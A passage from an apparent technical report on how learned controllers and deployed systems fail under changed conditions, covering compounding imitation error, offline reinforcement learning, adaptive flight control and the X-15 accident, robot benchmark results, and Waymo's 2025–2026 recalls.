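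Cloning might seem safe in a system that is stable in both ways, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it need not be. They considered policies that are smooth, react only to the current state, and add no noise except noise that is independent of the state. For any algorithm that produces such policies, there is a task in which the system and the expert are smooth, deterministic and stable, yet the error in use is at least

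C₂ · min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, cap)

where εₙ is, up to a constant, the error achievable on the expert's own runs with n demonstrations. The factor 1.05ᵀ is 132 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Growth stops at a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. In simplified form, the state has a forward and a sideways direction, and the expert's runs contain only forward movement. The learner can copy the response to forward movement, but it can't learn the right response, k, to a sideways deviation from this data. With one choice of numbers in the construction, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by 1.5 + k in one system and by k − 0.875 in the other. The deviation shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, and no value of k achieves that in both systems. The best compromise, k = −0.3125, makes the deviation about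 1.19 times larger at each step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 within 40 steps.

Both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing. The first would be stable only because forward and sideways movement interact, and copying the expert's response to forward movement cancels that interaction. The learner must therefore either imitate the expert badly or risk making the system unstable. In simulations of the full construction, the error on held-out data kept falling during training while the error in use rose, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

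If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be as large as 2ᵀ for any algorithm and any kind of policy, so a deviation of one in a million can become large within 20 steps. These are worst cases, and they assume that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could rule out every policy that makes the system unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning avoids exponential growth when the expert's states are spread widely enough.

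### When chunking and noise prevent the growth

Many robot developers already use action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions from one observation and carries them all out before using another observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough. The policy's error in use then stays within a constant factor of its error on the expert's runs, however long the task is. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in the system that its own predictions imply.

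Chunking works because a deviation has time to fade before the policy reacts to it. In the first of the two systems above, if the actions don't respond to a sideways deviation of 1, it grows to 1.69 after two steps, then shrinks to 0.62 after ten and 0.07 after 20. A two-step chunk would therefore be too short. Planning ahead isn't enough if the policy replans at every step, because it then reacts to each deviation immediately.

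Chunking makes errors worse in a system that needs constant correction, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed on a simulated running robot. For such a system, the demonstrations have to change. The developers add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off course, and the expert's next actions bring it back. Deviations are largest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most information about the corrections the policy will need most.

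Training on a mixture of noisy and undisturbed runs gives an error that grows at most in proportion to T, if the system and the expert are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable. Unlike DAgger, this requires only one round of data collection and doesn't require letting a half-trained policy take control. But someone still has to disturb the machine deliberately, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be unsuitable for tasks that need great dexterity.

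### Policies that copy their own past actions

Memory should help a policy, but it can also make a cloned policy worse. Bagnell describes a flying robot that dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding another, and he considered memory the best hope of improvement. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the harm using the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera's view includes the dashboard, a policy can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it then brakes only when the light is already on. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to react to pedestrians.

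The light is a spurious feature. In the demonstrations it coincides with braking because the driver had a reason to brake, but in use it only reflects the policy's own last action. Past observations cause the same problem even without the light, because they show what the driver was just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a policy acts ten times a second and the driver switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds. Repeating the previous action is then right 98% of the time, but a car that follows this rule will never set off again after stopping at a red light.

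Wang and colleagues had measured the effect in a near-photorealistic driving game. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their results for two identical networks, one of which also received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score on held-back data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
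| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The network with history drove worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better. The collision counts vary too much to be conclusive on their own, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in several games and simulated control tasks. In Pong, for example, the extra input reduced the error on held-out data but also lowered the score.

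Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find which subset contains the true causes. The developer can run policies that use different subsets and compare their rewards, or ask an expert about the situations where the subsets disagree most. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, but still required running the policies. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* needs only recorded data, because the spurious feature is already known to be the previous action.

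Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes such failures to covariate shift from feedback instead. The two accounts are compatible, since relying on the wrong input may cause a policy to handle a covariate shift badly. According to the 2026 paper, each version of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

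The paper also describes a version of this problem that more data can't solve. A second network learns to correct a robot's existing policy by predicting the operator's action minus the policy's proposed action. If the proposed action is also an input, the network can reproduce that part of the target exactly by copying it.

### Learning from rewards in a fixed log

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards instead of an expert's actions, so the policy can in principle do better than the people whose data it uses. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. They repeatedly move Q(s, a) towards

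r + 0.99 · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. In offline reinforcement learning, the data are a fixed log, such as records of human driving, and the policy can't try anything out during training.

The maximum causes this problem because it runs over all actions, while the log contains outcomes only for actions that somebody took. It therefore tends to select an action whose value the network has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 1.54. Each update passes this excess back to the previous state, and if new errors arise at every state, the overestimate can build up to about 150 (0.99 × 1.54/0.01). If the policy could try the action, it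 would soon receive a lower reward than estimated, and the estimate would be corrected.

For example, a log of careful driving contains no icy bends taken at high speed. If going slightly faster always saved time in the log, the network may extrapolate that going much faster would be even better.

Conservative methods lower the value of actions that the log doesn't support. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss:

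α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)]

where a_log is the action in the log. Suppose that action has an estimated value of 10, and the only alternative, which never occurs in the log, has 12. The penalty then pushes the alternative down and the logged action up, each with a strength of 0.88α. Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), avoids evaluating absent actions during training. It estimates how good the better actions in the log are and uses that in place of the maximum.

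A large α keeps the policy close to what people did in the log, which loses much of the advantage over imitation, while a small α leaves the overestimates in place. Choosing α without trying out the policy is another case of choosing settings without deployment data. Rewards don't stop small errors from compounding, either. The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to offline reinforcement learning when the log contains only an expert's runs.

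### Models that change the population they predict

A deployed model can also change the people or places it makes predictions about, as when all of the lender's applicants started wearing Oxfords. Developers usually respond by retraining on the new data, and the retrained model changes the population again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which this cycle settles on a stable model.

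Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution that results from deploying it. Each retraining picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. Three quantities decide what happens. The sensitivity s is the furthest that the distribution can move per unit of change in θ. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or in θ. The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Repeated retraining converges if

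sβ/γ < 1

Suppose two models have parameters that differ by 1. The data they produce differ by at most s, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most sβ. Since the curvature is at least γ, the minima found by retraining are at most sβ/γ apart. If sβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining shrinks the difference, and all starting points lead to the same model.

The police patrols from the start of this report give a simple numerical example. Suppose a district would record 50 offences a month without patrols, and each forecast offence adds s recorded offences, because a higher forecast brings more patrols, which find more crime. The model is a single number θ, the forecast. Its loss is ½(y − θ)², where y is the number of offences recorded, so β and γ are both 1 and the condition is s < 1.

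| Month | Forecast if s = 0.5 | Forecast if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 122 |
| 3 | 90 | 196 |
| 4 | 95 | 286 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 393 |

With s = 0.5, the forecasts settle at 100 and from then on match the record every month. An accuracy check would show no error, even though half of the recorded offences were recorded only because the police sent patrols in response to the forecast. With s = 1.2, the forecasts keep rising until the police run out of patrols.

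Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can settle on a model that isn't the best one available, once each model's effect on the data is taken into account. The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, whose loss has no guaranteed minimum curvature. Developers also rarely know s before deployment, because the data they have by then don't show how people will react to the model.

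## How well do controllers built to tolerate changed conditions work?

Control engineers dealt with changing conditions in closed loops long before machine-learning researchers did. An aircraft's tail surfaces, for example, have a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of space, so no single control setting suits a whole flight. Some of the engineers' remedies have close counterparts in robot learning, and both fail in similar ways.

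### Feedback and its margins

A controller uses feedback if it measures the results of its actions and corrects whatever error remains. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and steers back in proportion to x. Then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − gk·xₜ = (1 − gk)·xₜ

where the gain k is how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and g is how strongly the car responds. With k = 0.5 and g = 1, the error halves at every step. If the road becomes slippery and g drops to 0.5, the error still shrinks by a quarter per step and eventually disappears. Without feedback, a steering movement planned for the dry road would leave half the error in place.

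Too strong a reaction makes the loop unstable. If gk exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the car swings further and further from side to side. With k = 0.5, g could rise to four times its normal value before this happens. Engineers call this factor the gain margin, and delay reduces it. If the controller acts on measurements that are one step old, gk must stay below 1, so the margin is only 2. With measurements two steps old, the limit is about 0.62 and the margin is 1.24.

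Robust control uses one fixed controller that stays stable for every g in a range chosen beforehand. This range is much like the set of distributions in distributionally robust optimisation. To stay stable across the whole range, the controller has to make smaller corrections. If g can be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, k has to stay below 0.5 even without delay. With k = 0.4, a car on the slipperiest road corrects only a fifth of its error per step, whereas k = 2 would correct all of it in one step.

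Gain scheduling avoids this compromise by measuring a condition, such as air pressure, and looking up a suitable gain in a table. It works only if the engineers measure the right condition and the table covers it. Adaptive control needs no table because it adjusts the gain during use according to how the machine responds.

### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew above 350,000 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how one of the three aircraft adapted to changing air pressure. The system raised its gain until the control loop just began to oscillate. It then measured the oscillation and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew too large. In the lane-keeping example, this would keep gk near its limit without anyone having to know g.

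The system flew 65 times and mostly worked well. Engineers could design it without accurate knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics, and it kept working after later changes, such as a thick experimental coating on one side of the tail. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft. It was better during the return from high altitude, when it damped oscillations earlier.

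The control system's weak point was its hydraulic actuators, which could move the tail surfaces by only about 26 degrees per second. When the system commanded faster movement, the surfaces lagged, which reduced stability as a delay would. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no movement available for roll. Large, slow signals could also mask the small oscillation that the system used to set its gain, causing the gain to rise above the stable limit. Engineers recognised the actuator problem early in development, but it still made the plane briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

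*The X-15 3-65 Accident* reports that on 15 November 1967 an X-15 entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. According to NASA's 1971 account, the pilot, Michael Adams, had just recovered from a spin when the actuators reached their limit again. The plane lost damping and effective control, and its motions continued until the forces broke it apart, killing Adams.

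NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, not to the control system. A later review concluded that several faults, each of which had seemed harmless in its own subsystem, combined to cause the accident. The control system's oscillation was one of them (NASA, 2015).

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive control. NASA kept using adaptive control, and the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15 design. One accident is not enough to tell whether adaptive control is more dangerous than a fixed gain, but the engineers had already seen the failure that destroyed this aircraft.

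### Dynamics missing from the model

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable for any machine of a known form. In 1985, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that such controllers could become unstable if the machine had "unmodelled dynamics", behaviour that the engineer's equations left out.

Their best-known example assumes a machine whose output y follows

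dy/dt = −y + 2u

where u is the control input. With feedback −k·y, this is stable for every k above −0.5, so the theory sets no upper limit on the gain. The actual machine also has a fast component, comparable to an actuator that takes a fraction of a second to respond. With that component included, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17.

The adaptive rule changes k at a rate of γ·e·y, where e is the output minus its target and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose a disturbance adds an oscillation of amplitude 0.5 to the measured output. The oscillation is part of both e and y, so their product averages about 0.5²/2 = 0.125 even when the average error is zero. With γ = 1, k would rise from 1 to 17 in about two minutes at that rate, and sooner in practice because the oscillation grows as k approaches the limit. The average output stays on target for much of that time, so little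 seems to be wrong.

Engineers responded with several remedies. The controller can use a dead zone, which means it stops adapting when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. It can also keep k within fixed bounds, or constantly pull k back towards a preset value. In the example, with a preset value of 1, removing a tenth of the excess every second would hold k at about 2.25, where the pull cancels the rise of 0.125 per second. But the engineer must know the size of the disturbance beforehand to set a dead zone, the safe range of k to set bounds, and a good preset value to pull k towards. Restoring a network's original parameters during test-time adaptation is a cruder version of pulling k back.

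Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the conditions of the X-15 crash in a detailed simulation and designed a "provably correct" adaptive controller (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). Such a proof covers only the dynamics and disturbances that its assumptions describe.

### Training in randomised simulations

Domain randomisation brings a similar idea to learned policies. Developers train a policy in simulation and vary the simulator's settings z, such as friction, lighting and camera angle, from one run to the next. Training looks for the policy π that solves

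minimise over π: E_z[cost of π in a simulator with settings z]

If simulated training conditions vary widely enough, the real world should be just one more variation for the policy. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. On real images it was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres, close enough for a robot to pick the objects up. A year later, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to requested orientations. The real hand reached a median of 13 orientations in a row after training with randomised physics and appearance, compared with zero after training without randomisation.

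OpenAI's policy had a memory, so it could in principle infer from the block's movements how slippery or heavy the block was and adjust its actions, which amounts to a learned form of adaptive control. A policy without memory, like a robust controller, has to find one compromise for all conditions, and training it on a very wide range of conditions can make it slow or clumsy.

The method covers only what the developers vary. A policy trained with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0 has no examples of ice at 0.1, and varying the friction doesn't prepare it for a delayed camera signal.

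### Changing a robot's conditions on purpose

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of table-top tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time under normal conditions, 92.4% with a new background, 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% when the arm started in a different position. The success rate of another model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with the camera change and to 6.6% with the new starting position.

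Rewording the instructions did less harm, but only because the models made little use of them. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

π0 did much better in a real-robot comparison a month later. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested it on a two-armed robot that had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold shorts. Its average success rate was 72.3% under familiar conditions, 66.8% with the objects in random positions and 58.5% when the objects were also new. ACT, a smaller model trained from scratch for each task, fell from 48.3% to 17.8% and then 5.5%.

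The training data may explain part of π0's better result. The demonstrations for the real robot already included many object positions, so moving an object was a milder shift. ACT learned from similar demonstrations, though, so variety in the task data was not enough by itself. π0 had also learned from more than 10,000 hours of other robot data. The lighting and the white tabletop never changed, so the experiment did not test how either controller handles changes in them.

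### Gains from more varied training

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied conditions. The table compares its success rate on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent, with those of other models, including NEO-VLA. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced NEO-VLA.

| Model | Moved camera | New starting position | Changed object layout | All seven kinds of change |
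|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same model with varied demonstrations | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| π0.5 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| NEO-VLA | 94.5 | 72.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

Camera changes are now close to solved on this benchmark, though most models failed under them a year earlier. Fan and colleagues attribute NEO-VLA's robustness partly to feeding pixels directly into the main network instead of first passing them through a separately trained vision network. They caution that small differences in the table mean little because the published scores come from different training data and simulator versions.

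The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. In another simulated test with randomised scenes, NEO-VLA succeeded 69.4% of the time when its last stage of training mixed robot data with ordinary image and language tasks, but 10.7% of the time when that stage used robot data alone. The version trained on robot data alone could also no longer produce valid text. As with CLIP, narrow fine-tuning removed much of the benefit of broad pretraining.

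The gains from varied demonstrations did not carry over to a different set of changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. Success rates were 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions, but fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% with changes made before the start and between 35.3% and 81.8% with changes made during the work. On the changes made before the start, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 59.2% with the LIBERO-Plus demonstrations, and the jointly trained version without them averaged 59.3%.

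Training on the same kinds of change as in the test helped, but did not always solve the problem. The benchmark's developers fine-tuned π0.5 on five kinds of change and tested it on tasks left out of that training. With an obstacle in the robot's path, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera calibration, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

### Which changes remain hard?

Moved objects and new goals are still difficult for these controllers. On LIBERO-Pro, an earlier benchmark, NEO-VLA succeeded 98.0% of the time with reworded instructions but only 3.0% with objects in new positions and 6.3% with changed tasks. NEO-VLA scored much higher for object layout on LIBERO-Plus, partly because that category includes easier cases that only add distracting objects. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that policies reached for an object's usual location after it had been moved, and made the same grasping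 movement after it had been taken away. The paper notes that this behaviour alone does not prove that the policies memorised their training runs.

In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), partly or completely hiding the target object from the cameras reduced six models' success rates by only 4 to 12 percentage points, presumably because the models had already learned where to reach. Delaying, freezing or replaying the images from one camera reduced success rates from 92–99% to 17–35%.

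Timing is a problem for actions too. In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models kept on average only 48% of their normal success when their commands reached the robot late, but 70% when some commands were lost. The lane-keeping example suggests that this is because feedback can correct a missed command at the next step, whereas a constant delay makes every correction out of date. The most damaging changes were a partly blocked view, which left 33% of normal success, and errors in the measured position of the gripper, which left 39%.

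*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes a fixed change in how the robot executes commands. With this change, 15 of the 17 policies had success rates of 5% or less, while the other two still succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. This is close to the problem Rohrs and colleagues described, because the policies had learned to control a machine that responded differently.

Changes can do much more harm in combination than alone. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the effects were independent, it should have succeeded roughly 65% of the time under both, but it managed 12.5%. The other four policies tested also scored between 9% and 13% under both changes. The test had eight tasks, so these scores could mean that each policy could still do just one of them, and the exact figure may depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

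Pausing after a change, a simple fallback, raised the success rates of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points but lowered that of OpenVLA-OFT by 16. Another fallback, replaying actions from an undisturbed run, made all five policies worse. Observing the scene more often had mixed effects. Average success in five difficult situations was 21.6% when policies carried out their whole planned sequence before observing again, 24.1% when they carried out half of it and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

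### What do simulated success rates show about real use?

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) checked a simulated benchmark against a real robot. They trained the controller ACT on five tasks and tested it on each task under normal conditions and under six changes, with 20 real trials for each of the 35 combinations. Real success rates accounted for about half of the variation in simulated success rates (R² = 0.49). On their fitted line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to 58% in simulation. Some of the scatter is due to chance, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 trials.

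The simulator was better at predicting relative losses. When Morgan and colleagues expressed each result as a share of normal success, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average. This is accurate enough to identify a change that halves a robot's success, but not to choose between two policies a few points apart. The check varied colours, lighting, object size and the instruction, but not the camera position or the objects' starting positions, which are among the hardest changes. In simulation, random starting positions reduced ACT's success by 22% with one arm and 41% with two.

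Other evidence from real robots is limited but suggests the same. In 200 real-robot runs for *LIBERO-VPro*, missing camera views and unfamiliar layouts caused problems, as they had in simulation, while the effect of delayed images depended on the task and the model. Fan and colleagues tested NEO-VLA on three real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each. It succeeded in 12, 17 and 13 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 10, 14 and 13. These samples are too small to show whether either model is better.

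High scores on short table-top tasks are also weak evidence of how well a controller will do longer jobs. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test how changes affect simulated household tasks such as washing lettuce. Before changing anything, they screened 16 tasks and kept the four that the policy could complete in at least 12 of 20 attempts.

Even a perfectly accurate simulator would not give the failure rate in use, because that rate depends on how often each condition occurs, as with the mix of dark and light roads. Developers can learn how often conditions occur only from records of actual use. A benchmark also can't include a change that nobody thought of.

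## What happened when deployed systems met conditions their makers already knew about?

Many failures in deployed systems come from changes that someone had anticipated. Some of the best-documented involve Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in US cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls for situations familiar to drivers: stopped school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes (two recalls) and officers directing traffic.

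Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means new software or tighter limits on where and when the cars may drive. US law still requires the company to describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and publishes the company's reports. In its reports on school buses, floods and the first freeway recall, Waymo doesn't say which parts of the system learned from data and which parts engineers wrote as rules, so readers can't tell whether a learned model was at fault.

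### School buses and a software update

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and stay stopped until these signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for school buses but set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two features. An older feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Another predicts what other road users will do, and Waymo changed it in a software release dated 20 August. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove off to clear the way.

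Waymo had replaced the software that produced the older feature's inputs, so those inputs changed even though the roads and buses had not. This resembles a covariate shift inside the system, though it could also be called a software bug. The prediction software may well be a learned model, but its predictions could have caused the problem without becoming worse on average.

The first known case was on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why their cars were passing more school buses. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

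It is less clear whether the correction worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by late November, including five after Waymo told it about software changes. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the new software, since the rollout took until 17 November. But the district reported more violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened its own investigation in Austin.

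### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had prepared for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its decision before it goes. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

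In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes cars that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking other Waymo cars. Before Waymo published its explanation, he suggested three possible causes. The power cut could have disrupted wireless communications, the cars could have rejected what the remote workers proposed, or the company could have lacked a good way to manage more requests than its staff could handle. Waymo's account supports the third, though it omits how many requests there were and how long cars waited.

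A calculation with invented figures shows how a 2.5-fold increase in requests per car can leave half of such a fleet waiting. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 50 minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 25 requests a minute. The cars send 20 requests a minute, so few of them wait long. If dark signals make each car request help once every 20 minutes of driving, the cars send 50 requests a minute at first, and the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 500 cars are waiting and the other 500 send 25 requests a minute. Each request then takes about 20 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

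This was covariate shift. Dark signals were familiar and the right response to each one had not changed, but they had become far more common. The fallback failed, and Waymo's account does not suggest that a learned model misread the signals. Waymo had introduced the fallback as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says it worked in smaller outages. The cars were also in a closed loop, because each one that stopped made the traffic worse for the others.

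Smith described the conditions as unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans for overwhelmed remote assistants and driverless cars blocking roads. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had also recommended planning for such emergencies. During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park. It later began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would request confirmation less often.

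### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt.

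Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for floodwater. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have prevented the accident, because the car had already detected the danger. The fault was in the policy, which chose the wrong action. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, which may be why the software treated these roads differently, but the recall report doesn't explain the choice. Floods are a covariate shift if they were rarer in Waymo's training data than on the road, but the report doesn't show that a lack of training examples caused the failure.

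Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are meant to work. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company called this an interim remedy while it developed a final one. The remedy did not change what a car does when it reaches deep water, so its success depended on predicting where the water would be. In November 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in floods again.

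### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures are the clearest case of a problem returning after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events that led to the June recall. The news reports *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the filing from November. The table combines these reports with the statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

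| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
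| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed lanes. Waymo updates the software on 6 November. |
| 5 or 9 November | Three cars enter a closed construction area. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. |

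According to the June report, the cars that entered construction zones in May failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise cones is a perception error, which more varied training images might reduce. But better recognition would not help a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them because it gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

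Waymo's June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote workers help more when a car had entered one. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the cars' return on 29 July, about two months before the next series of incidents began.

The sources disagree about when in November three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites a DMV spokesperson who dated it to 5 November, while Rivers, relying on the recall documents, gives 9 November. KQED's report of 17 November placed it in the previous week, which fits the later date. There may also have been two such incidents. The date matters because Waymo had updated its software on 6 November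 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". If the later date is right, the cars entered the lanes three days after the update.

The June recall covered 13 entries in just over five weeks, and the November one covered 11 in just under six. Neither series led to collisions or injuries. The June update did not eliminate the failure, and these counts can't show whether it made the failure rarer without data on how far the cars drove on freeways in each period or how many closures they passed correctly.

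The California order also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where police were carrying out a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the company had already made corrections after the events of May.

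The ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. It had been driving on them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, and at the end of November the company was still working on a final remedy.

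A closed lane can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is a map and the car's position, closing a lane is a concept shift, because the correct action at the same position has changed. If the input includes the camera images, it is a covariate shift, because cones mean the same as always and only how often they appear has changed. The second description fits the May entries better, since the cars drove between cones that were in plain view. The failure is harder to excuse because the cars had the information they needed.

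### Officers directing traffic

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls together, one for closed lanes and a second for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Rivers, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had corrected the software before filing the second recall.

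Waymo knew about this situation too. Its account of the San Francisco power cut, published 11 months earlier, mentioned that police had to direct traffic at intersections with dark signals. The type of shift again depends on the input. If a model's only input is the traffic light, an officer's raised hand creates a concept shift, because a green light no longer means go. For a model that can also detect the officer and interpret the gesture, the scene is only a rare kind of input.

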